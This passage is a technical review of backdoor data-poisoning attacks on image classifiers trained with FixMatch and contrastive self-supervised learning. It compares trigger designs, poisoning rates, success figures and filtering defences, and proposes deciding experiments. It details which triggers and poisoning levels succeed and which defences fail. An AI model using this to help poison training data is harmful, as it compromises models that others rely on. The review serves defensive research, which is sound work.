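Connor and Emanuele's results conflict with the claim of Shejwalkar and colleagues that a trigger should span the whole image. Against FixMatch, an 8×8 patch, covering 64 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image (about 6%), succeeded 94.50% of the time. The four-corner trigger, which covers only 36 pixels if its patches are the size that Turner and colleagues used, reached 90.04% in the same comparison. A 4×4 patch, with 16 pixels, reached 1.37%.

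A trigger therefore does not have to cover the whole image, but a small one can fail completely. Blanking is part of the reason. The blanked 16×16 square in the earlier example completely covers a central 4×4 patch in 58% of its possible positions and a central 8×8 patch in 28%, so the larger patch stays at least partly visible much more often.

This advantage disappears in the extreme corner of the image, where the square rarely covers a patch of either size completely. If covering half the patch is enough to disable it, the chance of disabling it is at least about 2% for a 4×4 patch and 5% for an 8×8 one, according to a formula by Lee and colleagues. By that measure, the larger patch is slightly easier to disable. But a half-covered 8×8 patch still has 32 visible pixels, twice as many as an intact 4×4 patch.

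The number of pixels that remain visible may therefore matter more than the share of the patch that survives. But neither calculation suggests a difference as large as 1.37% against 94.50%. The feedback through pseudo-labels could help explain this gap. A slightly weaker trigger might never raise the model's confidence enough to bring in the more difficult images, while a slightly stronger one might bring them in and become even stronger as a result. Testing patches of intermediate sizes would show whether success rises gradually or jumps at some point.

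The small patch in Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments succeeded only about 10% of the time against FixMatch. Having fewer labelled images (100, compared with Connor and Emanuele's 250) is probably not the reason. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* reports a success rate of 13.4% for a small patch on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and the same poisoning rate of 0.2%. The grid reached 93.8% with the same number of labels and the same poisoning rate. The grid clearly has an advantage when few images are poisoned, either because it covers the whole image or because of some other property.

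Feng and Li's 8×8 patches, however, worked much less well with the same number of target-class carriers. They had 16 times as many labelled images as Connor and Emanuele. More labels make natural features easier to learn, so a patch could contribute less. Feng and Li also prepared their triggers and carriers differently, so patch size is not the only possible explanation for the gap.

### How many poisoned images are needed

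The studies also disagree about how the number of poisoned images affects the attack. Connor and Emanuele poisoned between 0.08% and 5% of the training set. Their attack failed below 0.6%, or 300 images, but still succeeded at the highest rates. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the grid worked best between 0.2% and 0.4% and less well above that range. The table compares the two sets of experiments for FixMatch on CIFAR-10.

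| | Connor and Emanuele | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 250 | 100 |
| Poisoned images in the main experiments | 500 | 100 |
| Range of poisoned images tested | 40 to 2,500 | 50 to 250 |
| Main trigger | Patches in the four corners | Faint grid over the whole image |
| Carriers | Target-class images, with and without perturbations | Target-class images without perturbations |
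| Effect of using few images | Failed below 300 | Weaker below 100 |
| Effect of using many images | Still successful at 2,500 | Weaker above 200 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only numbers of poisoned images below the number at which Connor and Emanuele's attack began to work. The small patch failed with 100 poisoned images, but the four-corner trigger would probably have failed with that many too. The experiment therefore shows only that a patch failed with a number of images that was enough for the grid, not that patches fail in general.

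Much of the apparent conflict disappears if a whole-image trigger needs fewer poisoned images than a patch. The grid covers the whole picture, so most distorted views contain a large piece of it, and the model learns more about the trigger from each poisoned image. If a patch does need more, covering the whole image makes an attack more efficient but is not necessary for success. The 4×4 patch suggests that below some minimum size, 500 poisoned images are not enough.

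The disagreement at the high end is harder to resolve. Shejwalkar and colleagues saw a decline in all three combinations they tested (FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, and ReMixMatch on CIFAR-10), so it is unlikely to be specific to one dataset or algorithm. They attribute it to wrong pseudo-labels, as Connor and Emanuele do for the failure of strongly perturbed carriers. The two studies agree that mixed labels can prevent a backdoor, but disagree on whether adding more poisoned images leads to mixed labels.

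The type of trigger could account for this. The four-corner trigger leaves more than 96% of the image unchanged, so an unperturbed horse remains easy to recognise however many other horses carry the trigger. The grid alters the whole image, so the model may have more trouble labelling images that carry it. If the model labels some of them "deer" early in training, it may begin to associate the grid with deer and give other images with the grid the same label. The more images carry the grid, the further such an error could spread, much as an accidental label spread through Carlini's chain. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test whether errors spread in this way.

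The number of labelled images could also matter, since a model with ten labels per class is more likely to make early mistakes than one with 25. Feng and Li's whole-image pattern succeeded with 500 poisoned images, but their model had 400 labels per class. A whole-image trigger may work at a higher poisoning rate only when the model's pseudo-labels are reliable from the start.

Training time is another possible cause. Shejwalkar and colleagues used only a quarter of their usual FixMatch training steps when they varied the number of poisoned images. A shorter run gives the model less time to correct wrong pseudo-labels. If the backdoor forms suddenly, some short runs may also stop before it forms, which could explain a low success rate.

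### An experiment that could decide the question

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test both kinds of trigger under the same conditions. They could train FixMatch on data poisoned with the grid, the four-corner trigger, and the 4×4 and 8×8 patches, using 100, 300, 500 and 2,500 poisoned images for each. The labelled images, carriers, target classes and training time would stay the same. Repeating the comparison with 100, 250 and 4,000 labelled images would show how much the results depend on the number of labels.

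If a trigger must cover the whole image, the patches should fail at every poisoning rate. If coverage only makes an attack more efficient, the 8×8 patch should catch up with the grid as more images are poisoned. If the grid became less effective but the patches did not, that would suggest that the grid interferes with the natural features of the images that carry it. If every trigger became less effective when there were only 100 labels, unreliable pseudo-labels would be the more likely cause.

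The researchers would need to record the pseudo-label and confidence of each poisoned image throughout training, as well as success rates, because a trigger can fail even when the images carrying it have the right labels. A control run could then keep the same images and triggers but fix the pseudo-labels of the poisoned images to the target class. If the decline in the grid's success rates at high poisoning rates disappeared in that run, wrong pseudo-labels would be its cause. If the decline remained, Shejwalkar and colleagues' explanation would be wrong. The researchers would need to run each combination several times and report the individual results, since a sudden rise can make two nearly identical runs end very differently.

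## Triggers in self-supervised learning

Self-supervised learning trains a feature extractor without labels or the pseudo-labels that an attack on FixMatch depends on, so training never links the trigger to a class label. Experiments since 2021 have found that a backdoor can still form.

### Contrastive training

Most of these experiments use contrastive training. It trains a network, the encoder, to turn each image into a list of numbers, its features. At each step, the trainer takes a batch of unlabelled images and makes two random views of each by cropping, flipping and recolouring it. Training then makes the features of two views of the same image more similar and pushes the features of different images apart. SimCLR, a widely used method, does both with one loss, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, write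 as

$$-\ln \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{x^-} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}}$$

Here x and x⁺ are two views of one image, the x⁻ are views of other images, f gives the features and τ is the temperature. The dot product measures similarity, with 1 for identical features and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a view has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner, and of 0.1 and 0 to views of two other images. The loss is then 0.37, and it falls to 0.29 if the similarity to the partner rises to 0.95.

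Two other methods, BYOL and SimSiam, only pull matching views together and use other means to stop all images from getting the same features.

After this training, someone fits a classifier to the encoder's features for a small set of clean, labelled images. The classifier never learns from the trigger, so the backdoor works only if the encoder already maps triggered images to features like those of the target class.

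### A patch on half of one class

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) used a coloured 50×50-pixel square as the trigger. They pasted it at random positions on half the images of one class in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,300 training images per class. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the training set.

The table shows how many triggered validation images the classifier wrongly assigned to the target class, averaged over ten pairs of class and trigger. The last column gives this as a share of the 4,950 images from other classes.

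| Training method | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| MAE | 13 | 82 | 1.7% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1.3% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1.2% |

The averages combine very different results for different target classes. With BYOL, the attack succeeded 74% of the time when the target class was "gas mask" and 6% when it was "vacuum cleaner".

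Saha and colleagues suggest that the square is easy to detect because it looks nearly the same in both views, so detecting it helps the encoder match them. Since the square appears only on images of the target class, the encoder learns it as part of that class's usual context.

MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF all pull views together, while MAE fills in hidden parts of an image, RotNet predicts how far an image has been rotated, and Jigsaw puts shuffled tiles in order. The last three methods' resistance fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. RotNet and Jigsaw reached a clean accuracy of only about 20%, so they may have learned few useful features of any kind. The researchers retrained the whole MAE network on labelled images, which may have weakened the backdoor.

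In a control experiment, Saha and colleagues put the trigger on only one of the two views, and MoCo v2 wrongly assigned 52 images to the target class, compared with 461 when both views had the trigger. An encoder can match a view that has the trigger to one that doesn't by ignoring the trigger, so in this case training probably works against the backdoor.

### A trigger in the frequency content

Random cropping often removes a trigger patch from at least one view, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) places the trigger in the image's frequency content.

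Any digital image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. A clear sky consists mostly of broad waves, while fur needs many fine ones. The frequency content is the amount of each wave in the image. Leaving out scaling constants, the discrete cosine transform describes an N×N image as

$$x_{ij} = \sum_{u,v} c_{uv}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2i+1)u}{2N}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2j+1)v}{2N}$$

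where x_ij is the value of the pixel in row i and column j, and c_uv is the amount of the wave with vertical frequency u and horizontal frequency v. Increasing one of these amounts adds the same faint ripple to every image, from edge to edge. The result closely resembles the grid trigger of Shejwalkar and colleagues, and it also works against FixMatch.

Li and colleagues added their trigger, a ripple, only to the colour channels, because people notice changes in colour less than changes in brightness. A crop still contains part of the ripple, although enlarging the crop to full size stretches it. But their training procedure also turned a fifth of the views grey, which erases the ripple. Both views of an image would therefore keep the trigger only 64% of the time.

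The attack poisoned 1% of the training set, all from the target class, and doubled the trigger's strength at test time. The table gives the range of success rates across SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, with a 5×5 patch for comparison.

| Dataset | Frequency trigger | Patch at random positions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.9–85.3% | 33.2–53.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.3–83.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 20.4–39.2% | 5.5–10.2% |

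The comparison has some limits. On CIFAR-100, 1% of the training set is the entire target class. The success rates also include test images that already belong to the target class, which can inflate them by up to ten points on CIFAR-10 when the true rate is low. The paper's headline figure of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 required a trigger five times as strong at test time as in training.

### How the trigger becomes tied to the class

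Li and colleagues explain the backdoor with a simple model. Suppose a picture of a dog, x, carries a trigger, r, and the features of the triggered picture are a weighted average of the two, (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r). The similarity between its two views is then

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

The first term compares the dog with itself, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the last compares the dog with the trigger. If α is 0.5 and training has raised the total to 0.9, the first two terms contribute at most 0.25 each, so the last must contribute at least 0.4 of a possible 0.5. The features of the dog and the trigger must then have an average similarity of at least 0.8, even though no label connected them.

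From this, Li and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average similarity between a triggered image from another class and a clean image of the target class:

$$\alpha - \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

Here ε is the most that the similarity of matching views can fall below 1. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.04 at α = 0.1, peaks at about 0.55 near α = 0.78, and is negative at α = 0.95. This suggests that a trigger can be too strong as well as too weak.

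However, the model's assumptions include much of its conclusion. All features must have length one, but a weighted average of two such vectors has length one only if they already point in the same direction. If the encoder rescales the average, the two views can match perfectly even when the dog and the trigger have unrelated features. The similarity also need not fall when its lower bound falls.

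The experiments support the explanation better than the derivation does. As Li and colleagues strengthened the trigger, the share of triggered images' nearest neighbours from the target class rose from 0 to 100% and then fell again. The attack's success rate also rose and fell, but at somewhat higher trigger strengths. In supervised training, success rose to about 100% and stayed there. An overly strong trigger probably hides the features of the dog, so the triggered images form a group separate from other dogs. This does not matter in supervised training, because a classifier can learn to give two separate groups the same label.

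Li and colleagues later observed this difference directly. In supervised training, the poisoned images formed a cluster separate from the clean images of the target class, while in contrastive training the two overlapped. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images were poisoned, about the same share as came from the class itself. The features for the trigger and for the clean classes also developed together inside the encoder. A classifier that used only the encoder's early layers had a clean accuracy of 64.5% and an attack success rate of 15.2%, and these rose to 83.1% and 86.4% when it used the later layers too.

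The classifier's mistakes are further evidence that the trigger becomes tied to features rather than to a label. Li and colleagues trained an encoder on data with "truck" as the target class, then used it on a dataset without that class. The classifier tended to label triggered images as buses, pickup trucks or trains. When Saha and colleagues targeted Rottweilers in the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the classifier also labeled many triggered images as other dog breeds.

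*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to a method that sorts images into groups without labels, even after training. A trigger that survived in both views severely disrupted the grouping of triggered images, though the effect varied by dataset. Zhou and colleagues explain this the same way as the earlier studies, and add that the method also trains both views to fall into the same group, which strengthens the link.

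### When the trigger appears in only one view

In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a backdoor forms when one view shows the trigger and the other shows the target object. They make each poisoned image by placing a target-class picture next to a picture from elsewhere that carries the trigger, so random crops often show one or the other. On ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded 64.8% to 97.1% of the time, depending on the training method. When they removed random cropping, success fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, although clean accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 36.1%.

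The backdoor forms when the trigger helps the encoder match two views. This explains why a trigger in one view works in the composite images but was almost useless in the control experiment by Saha and colleagues. In the control experiment, both views came from the same picture, so the encoder could match them by the features of the dog. In the composite images, the view with the trigger contains no dog, and the picture around the trigger varies from one poisoned image to the next. The trigger is therefore the only consistent clue that the other view will show the target class.

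### Blur reverses the ranking

Li and colleagues left out Gaussian blur, a common augmentation in contrastive training that averages neighbouring pixels. Their trigger uses fine waves, which blur removes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* that adding blur reduced the trigger's success rate on ImageNet-100 from 35.62% to 1.04%. The table compares the two triggers across three studies, all with SimCLR.

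| Study | Blur | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, frequency | ImageNet-100, patch | ImageNet-100, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | 33.2% | 85.3% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | No | 20.8% | 32.2% | 6.2% | 46.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | 69.2% | 22.0% | 33.9% | 0.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | No | not reported | 81.1% | not reported | not reported |

Blur explains why the frequency trigger did badly in the 2025 tests but not why the patch did so well. The patch's size may be one reason. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used a patch of 25 pixels, and Chen and colleagues used one of 64. Connor and Emanuele found that a 16-pixel patch failed against FixMatch and a 64-pixel patch succeeded. The amount of poison may also differ. Chen and colleagues report it as both 0.5% of CIFAR-10 and about 2,500 images, which would be 5%.

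The patch also worked better than in the original study by Saha and colleagues, even though the patch size and number of poisoned images were the same. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 50.9%, compared with about 9% in the original study. Part of the gap may come from the classifier, since Saha and colleagues found more wrong assignments when they fitted it with 10% of the labels instead of 1%.

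### Computed triggers and familiar distortions

Sun and colleagues trained a network against a simulated victim to generate a trigger that survives blur. On ImageNet-100, the trigger succeeded more than 96% of the time with all three training methods, and its patterns resembled the target class, such as tentacles for "nautilus". They argue that ordinary triggers work less well because contrastive training pushes different images apart, including poisoned images that share a trigger. A pattern that varies with the image may be less affected, although in supervised training variation made triggers harder to learn.

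However, the success rates overstate the effect of the poisoning. Chen and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the same trigger succeeded 80–90% of the time on encoders trained without any poisoned images. On that dataset, the trigger works mostly as an adversarial perturbation. On ImageNet-100, poisoning raised the success rate by between 23 and 47 percentage points.

A trigger can also fail because it resembles an augmentation. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested image warping, colour filters and other faint triggers that work well in supervised training, and found them less effective in self-supervised learning. If an encoder has learned to give an image the same features before and after recolouring, recolouring cannot serve as a trigger. Their attacker controls the training, so the experiment does not measure data poisoning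 alone, but the argument should apply to data poisoning too.

### What carries over from semi-supervised learning

The carriers still usually come from the target class, because the model must learn to associate the trigger with that class's features, but the attacker can find them without labels. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) selected similar images by clustering or by a measure of shared information, and reported effective backdoors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100.

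Covering the whole image with the trigger helps, but neither full coverage nor repetition is essential. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) argues that full coverage lets a model learn the trigger and the natural features together. However, the composite-image attack by Chen and colleagues succeeded up to 97.1% of the time with a single patch as its trigger, which neither covers the image nor repeats.

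A patch's position matters more in contrastive learning than in FixMatch, because a contrastive crop may keep only a fifth of the image, while FixMatch's weak augmentation shifts the image by only a few pixels. When Li and colleagues fixed their patch in the lower-right corner, it did no better than chance.

The need for noise resistance applies more narrowly in self-supervised learning, where the trigger has to survive the particular augmentations that the victim uses. The frequency trigger withstood random noise with a strength of 16 but not blur.

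The poisoned images also remain hard to identify by their loss in contrastive training. Li and colleagues tested anti-backdoor learning, which had failed against the grid trigger, and let it set aside 1% of the data. It found 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training.

It is less clear whether hard carriers help. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues had less success poisoning the most typical images of the target class than random ones (57.1% against 85.3% for SimCLR), as in supervised clean-label poisoning. On CIFAR-100 the results were mixed, with success rates for SimSiam ranging from 53.9% to 83.9% across selection methods. But at a poisoning rate of 1%, every method would select all 500 images in the class. Unless they used a lower rate on CIFAR-100, the 30-point range reflects variation between runs, and the CIFAR-10 difference could also be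 partly chance.

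## Filtering defences as a test of trigger properties

The grid trigger of Shejwalkar and colleagues and the frequency trigger from self-supervised learning both cover the whole image with a fine, repeating pattern. If a backdoor depends on that fine detail, removing the detail from the training images should prevent the backdoor. Two defences for semi-supervised learning try to remove it, so they also test which properties of a trigger matter.

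### The frequency trigger in semi-supervised learning

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* added the frequency trigger, a faint ripple, to 0.2% of the training images, the same share as for the grid. The table gives the frequency trigger's success rates without any defence. SemiReward is a newer algorithm that uses a separate model to judge the quality of pseudo-labels.

| Algorithm | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
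|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 90.2% | 84.6% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| FlexMatch | 93.4% | 86.4% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| MixMatch | 83.7% | 90.3% | 86.4% | 87.4% |
| SemiReward | 47.2% | 58.0% | 72.6% | 74.9% |

Against FixMatch, the ripple came within four points of the grid on every dataset except SVHN. Li and colleagues designed the ripple for training without pseudo-labels, so its success is fairly independent evidence that faint, repeating patterns across the whole image also work well in semi-supervised learning. But against SemiReward on CIFAR-10, the grid reached 89.6%, nearly twice the ripple's rate.

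### Blur, ruled-out classes and blending

The defence in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, called Backdoor Invalidator, has three parts. It begins with Gaussian blur, whose averaging weights follow a bell curve. The paper set the width of the curve, γ, to 1 pixel. A ripple that repeats every P pixels then keeps roughly this share of its height:

$$e^{-2\pi^2\gamma^2/P^2}$$

The CIFAR-10 grid has a one-pixel gap between bright pixels, so it repeats every 2 pixels, and blurring leaves only about 1% of its contrast. A ripple that repeats every 8 pixels would keep 73%. Blur therefore removes mainly fine detail, and it preserves the slight overall brightening that the grid adds.

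The next part, which teaches the model which classes an unlabelled image does not belong to, rules out class j at each step with probability

$$(1-p_j)\,\sigma$$

Here p_j is the probability the model gives class j, and σ is the share of images whose weak and strong views currently receive the same prediction. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model gives an image 0.7 for "horse" and 0.2 for "deer". Training then rules out "deer" 40% of the time and "horse" 15%. Early in training, σ is low, so the model learns little from its own unreliable predictions.

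The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the same classifier is best under this loss and the ordinary loss. The proof concerns accuracy and does not explain why the backdoor should fail. The change may work mainly by making the trigger slower to learn.

Another experiment supports this emphasis on early training. With 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the grid trigger was much less successful against a network pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs than against one trained from scratch, especially during the first 100,000 steps. The pretrained network could already recognise natural features, so learning the trigger improved its performance less.

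The last part blends unlabelled images with labelled ones. The full defence starts with ruled-out classes, then returns to ordinary pseudo-labels and adds the blending. It blurs the images throughout. The table shows how each part affected the grid attack on FixMatch.

| Parts in use | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, attack success | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
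| None | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.8% | 71.1% |
| Blur | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.2% | 59.4% |
| Ruled-out classes | 1.2% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| Blending | 26.7% | 93.9% | 53.8% | 70.4% |
| Blur and blending | 5.7% | 93.1% | 12.4% | 65.9% |
| Blur and ruled-out classes | 0.4% | 84.1% | 0.3% | 51.3% |
| All three | 2.5% | 93.4% | 3.2% | 65.4% |

Blur alone is the most direct test of whether the trigger depends on fine detail, because it changes neither the labels nor the loss. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the attack's success by about nine tenths and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The CIFAR-100 result is harder to interpret because accuracy fell by 11.7 points. The model had therefore also lost natural features and probably produced worse pseudo-labels, which could weaken a backdoor without any change to the trigger.

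The evidence is cleaner on the other two datasets. Blur reduced the grid's success from above 90% to 1.1% on SVHN and 4.5% on STL-10, while accuracy fell by 0.7 points on SVHN and rose by 0.8 on STL-10. However, the paper does not say whether the test images were also blurred. If they were, part of the drop in attack success would come from removing the trigger at test time, not from preventing the backdoor.

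### The cost of the full defence

The defence reduces clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, although the paper's abstract says it does not sacrifice clean accuracy. The paper's discussion acknowledges that accuracy sometimes falls.

The loss of clean accuracy also varies with the attack. With FixMatch on CIFAR-100, the defended model's clean accuracy was 70.6% against a small patch, 67.6% against the ripple and 65.4% against the grid. FlexMatch showed the same order. Poisoning cannot easily explain the difference, because only 100 of the 50,000 images carried the trigger. The paper mentions that a narrower blur was enough against the ripple, so the blur width may have varied with the attack, although the paper gives one width for all the main comparisons. A defender who does not know the trigger would have to choose the stronger blur and accept the larger loss.

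The defence also relies on labelled images. With only 40 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 78.1%, about ten points below what Sohn and colleagues reported for ordinary FixMatch without an attack. The defence weakened when more images carried the trigger. When the attacker poisoned all 500 target-class images in CIFAR-100, the grid succeeded 21.3% of the time and the ripple 14.5%. If every image in the class contains a pattern, the model may be able to learn from what remains of it after blurring.

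### Changing only the finest waves

Unlabeled Data Purification, a defence by Lee and colleagues, alters the fine detail more precisely. It applies the discrete cosine transform to each unlabelled image, changes only the highest-frequency components and rebuilds the image. For CIFAR-10, it changes the 16 × 16 block with the highest horizontal and vertical frequencies, out of 32 × 32 components in each colour channel. It requires no extra clean data.

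The researchers tried three changes on FixMatch with the grid trigger. The last column shows their measure of image quality as a typical change per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Change to the finest waves | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Typical pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.54% | 92.80% | 0 |
| Set to zero | 0.72% | 90.52% | 5.7 |
| Replaced with those of a labelled image | 0.00% | 88.86% | 7.5 |
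| Random noise added | 0.00% | 91.05% | 1.4 |

Lee and colleagues chose random noise for their main experiments. It reduced the grid's success rate against FixMatch to 0.00% on all four datasets and lowered accuracy by at most 1.75 points. It also reduced the frequency trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 91.20% to 0.00%, while accuracy fell from 94.38% to 92.89%. The main exception was ReMixMatch, against which the grid still succeeded 29.62% of the time on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the defence lowered ReMixMatch's accuracy from 72.60% to 61.82%. The researchers suspect that distribution alignment, which adjusts ReMixMatch's pseudo-labels, interferes with the defence.

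Setting the waves that are fine in both directions to zero supports the idea that the grid depends on fine detail, but it does not remove the whole grid. A grid of separate bright pixels also contains vertical and horizontal stripes, which are fine in only one direction. The backdoor can apparently fail while part of the trigger remains.

The result with noise is much harder to explain. The noise changes a typical pixel by about 1.4, while the grid in the researchers' example images brightens pixels by 30, so the trigger should still be easy to detect. Shejwalkar and colleagues had also designed it to withstand noise.

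A theorem in the paper does not resolve the puzzle. It assumes that the trigger fails once at least β of the n finest waves have changed, however small the changes are. If each wave changes independently with the same probability q, the chance of failure is at least

$$\sum_{L=\beta}^{n}\binom{n}{L}\,q^{L}(1-q)^{\,n-L}$$

For example, this is 50% when n = 11, β = 6 and q = 0.5. The formula gives the correct number of altered waves, but only an experiment can show whether such slight alterations disable the trigger.

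The success rate of exactly zero is also lower than normal errors would produce. When Lee and colleagues applied the same treatment to clean training data, FixMatch still assigned 0.33% of triggered images to the target class. Its clean accuracy in that run was 87.96%, three percentage points lower than with poisoned data, so it is also uncertain how much the defence reduces clean accuracy.

A trigger can still cause errors when its success rate is zero. In a test that counted all misclassifications, not only those into the target class, a treated UDA model correctly classified 93.59% of clean images but only 77.47% of triggered ones.

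### Not every filter works

Lee and colleagues also tried three ordinary filters, applying them only to the unlabelled training images. The trigger stayed intact at test time, so a low attack success rate means the model had not learned the backdoor.

| Filter | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, accuracy lost | SVHN, attack success | SVHN, accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.42% | 28.01 points | 2.37% | 1.21 points |
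| Bilateral | 99.15% | 4.64 points | 99.84% | 0.18 points |
| Median | 1.12% | 50.48 points | 96.21% | 6.78 points |

The Gaussian result on SVHN agrees with *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* and doesn't have that paper's uncertainty about test images. On CIFAR-10, however, blur reduced accuracy by 28 points in Lee and colleagues' study and by only 1.6 in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*. Lee and colleagues had 100 labelled images instead of 4,000, and they left the labelled images sharp, so the model had to learn from two sets of images that looked different. They may also have used a wider blur.

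A bilateral filter smooths areas of similar colour but preserves sharp differences, which may include the grid's bright pixels. It did not affect the backdoor, so smoothing alone does not stop the attack. The median filter's result is harder to explain this way, because the filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. That should remove isolated bright pixels, but the grid attack still succeeded 96.21% of the time on SVHN.

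The two studies also differ on how well the backdoor survives fine-tuning. The grid's success rate was 86.5% in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* but 3.62% in Lee and colleagues' experiments after a poisoned FixMatch model was fine-tuned on clean labelled CIFAR-10 images. Both studies used the same kind of grid trigger, so training details probably account for much of the difference.

### Triggers without fine repeating detail

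The blur experiments are good evidence that the grid and the ripple depend on fine detail. They cannot show that every effective trigger does, because both studies concentrated on triggers with fine detail. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* also tested the small patch, Narcissus and DeHiB, but none succeeded more than 36% of the time against undefended FixMatch. Lee and colleagues considered only repeating triggers, on the grounds that others had performed poorly in earlier work.

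Some triggers without a fine repeating pattern work against FixMatch. Examples are Connor and Emanuele's 8×8 patch and the varying patterns used by Feng and Li, although both attacks used five times as many poisoned images as the grid attack. Neither defence study tested these triggers, so it is unknown how well they would survive blurring.

Smooth patterns that cover the whole image have worked less well. The ramp, wave and circles of Shejwalkar and colleagues all failed, though the number of poisoned images could be part of the reason. Yang and colleagues say that in supervised clean-label poisoning, earlier triggers that require no learning or optimisation are much less effective when the attacker can poison only a few images. Fine detail may therefore help a trigger work with fewer poisoned images without being necessary.

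Training models on fine and coarse grids of the same strength and coverage, with and without blur, would test this. If blur stopped only the fine grid, the loss of detail would be responsible. If it stopped both, damage to the natural features or pseudo-labels would be a more likely cause.

Attacks published since 2024 provide little direct evidence, because work on unlabelled images has largely moved to other kinds of training. Zhou and colleagues attack clustering, and Zhang and colleagues attack self-supervised learning. *DSBA* (2026) also attacks self-supervised learning, and adjusts its trigger during optimisation to make it harder to see. It reports that a pretrained network had trouble distinguishing images with the frequency trigger from ordinary augmented images, and infers that augmentation can disrupt such a trigger.

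The patch tested by Chen and colleagues and the computed triggers of Sun and colleagues show that, at least in self-supervised learning, triggers can work without relying on the fine detail that blur removes. However, the models in those tests did not have to assign a pseudo-label to each poisoned image. A trigger that survives blur there might still fail against FixMatch because it makes the images that carry it harder to recognise.

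## Theory of trigger strength and direction

Blur stops the grid and ripple triggers, which suggests that these backdoors depend on fine detail. Statistical theory may explain why. It predicts that a trigger works best where clean data varies least, and photographs vary much less from one pixel to the next than in their broad areas of light and colour. The theory also predicts that a trigger can be too strong in training. Most of the proofs assume that poisoned examples have the wrong labels, and some cover only linear models, so they apply only partly to clean-label and semi-supervised attacks.

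### The direction in which clean data thins out

An image with p colour values can be treated as a point in p-dimensional space. Adding a fixed trigger shifts every point by the same vector, whose direction represents the trigger's pattern and whose length represents its strength. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) uses this representation to analyse any attack with a constant trigger.

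Their model has two classes, 0 and 1. The attacker picks each training example with probability ρ, adds the trigger η and sets the label to 0, whatever it was before. The attack counts as successful if, as the amount of data grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and on triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as the error of a model trained on clean data. For triggered inputs, Wang and colleagues prove the bound

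$$r_{\text{triggered}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\, r_{\text{poisoned}} + \frac{C}{\rho^{a}}\Big[\max_{i=0,1} h_i\big(\|\eta\|/4\big)\Big]^{a}$$

Here r_poisoned is the model's error on data with the same mix of clean and poisoned examples as the training set. The function h_i(s) gives the share of clean examples in class i that lie at least a distance s from the class average along the trigger's direction. The constants C and a depend on how the error is measured. The bound for clean inputs has the same form, with 1 − ρ in place of ρ.

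More training data usually reduces the first term but not the second, which reflects how much clean and triggered data overlap. If many clean images already look like they contain the trigger, the model cannot easily give triggered images a different label.

Three factors determine the outcome of a backdoor attack: the poisoning rate, the trigger's direction and size, and the distribution of the clean data. A higher poisoning rate strengthens the backdoor but harms accuracy on clean inputs. For a trigger of a given size, the best direction is the one in which clean data thins out fastest. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution, this is the direction with the least variance.

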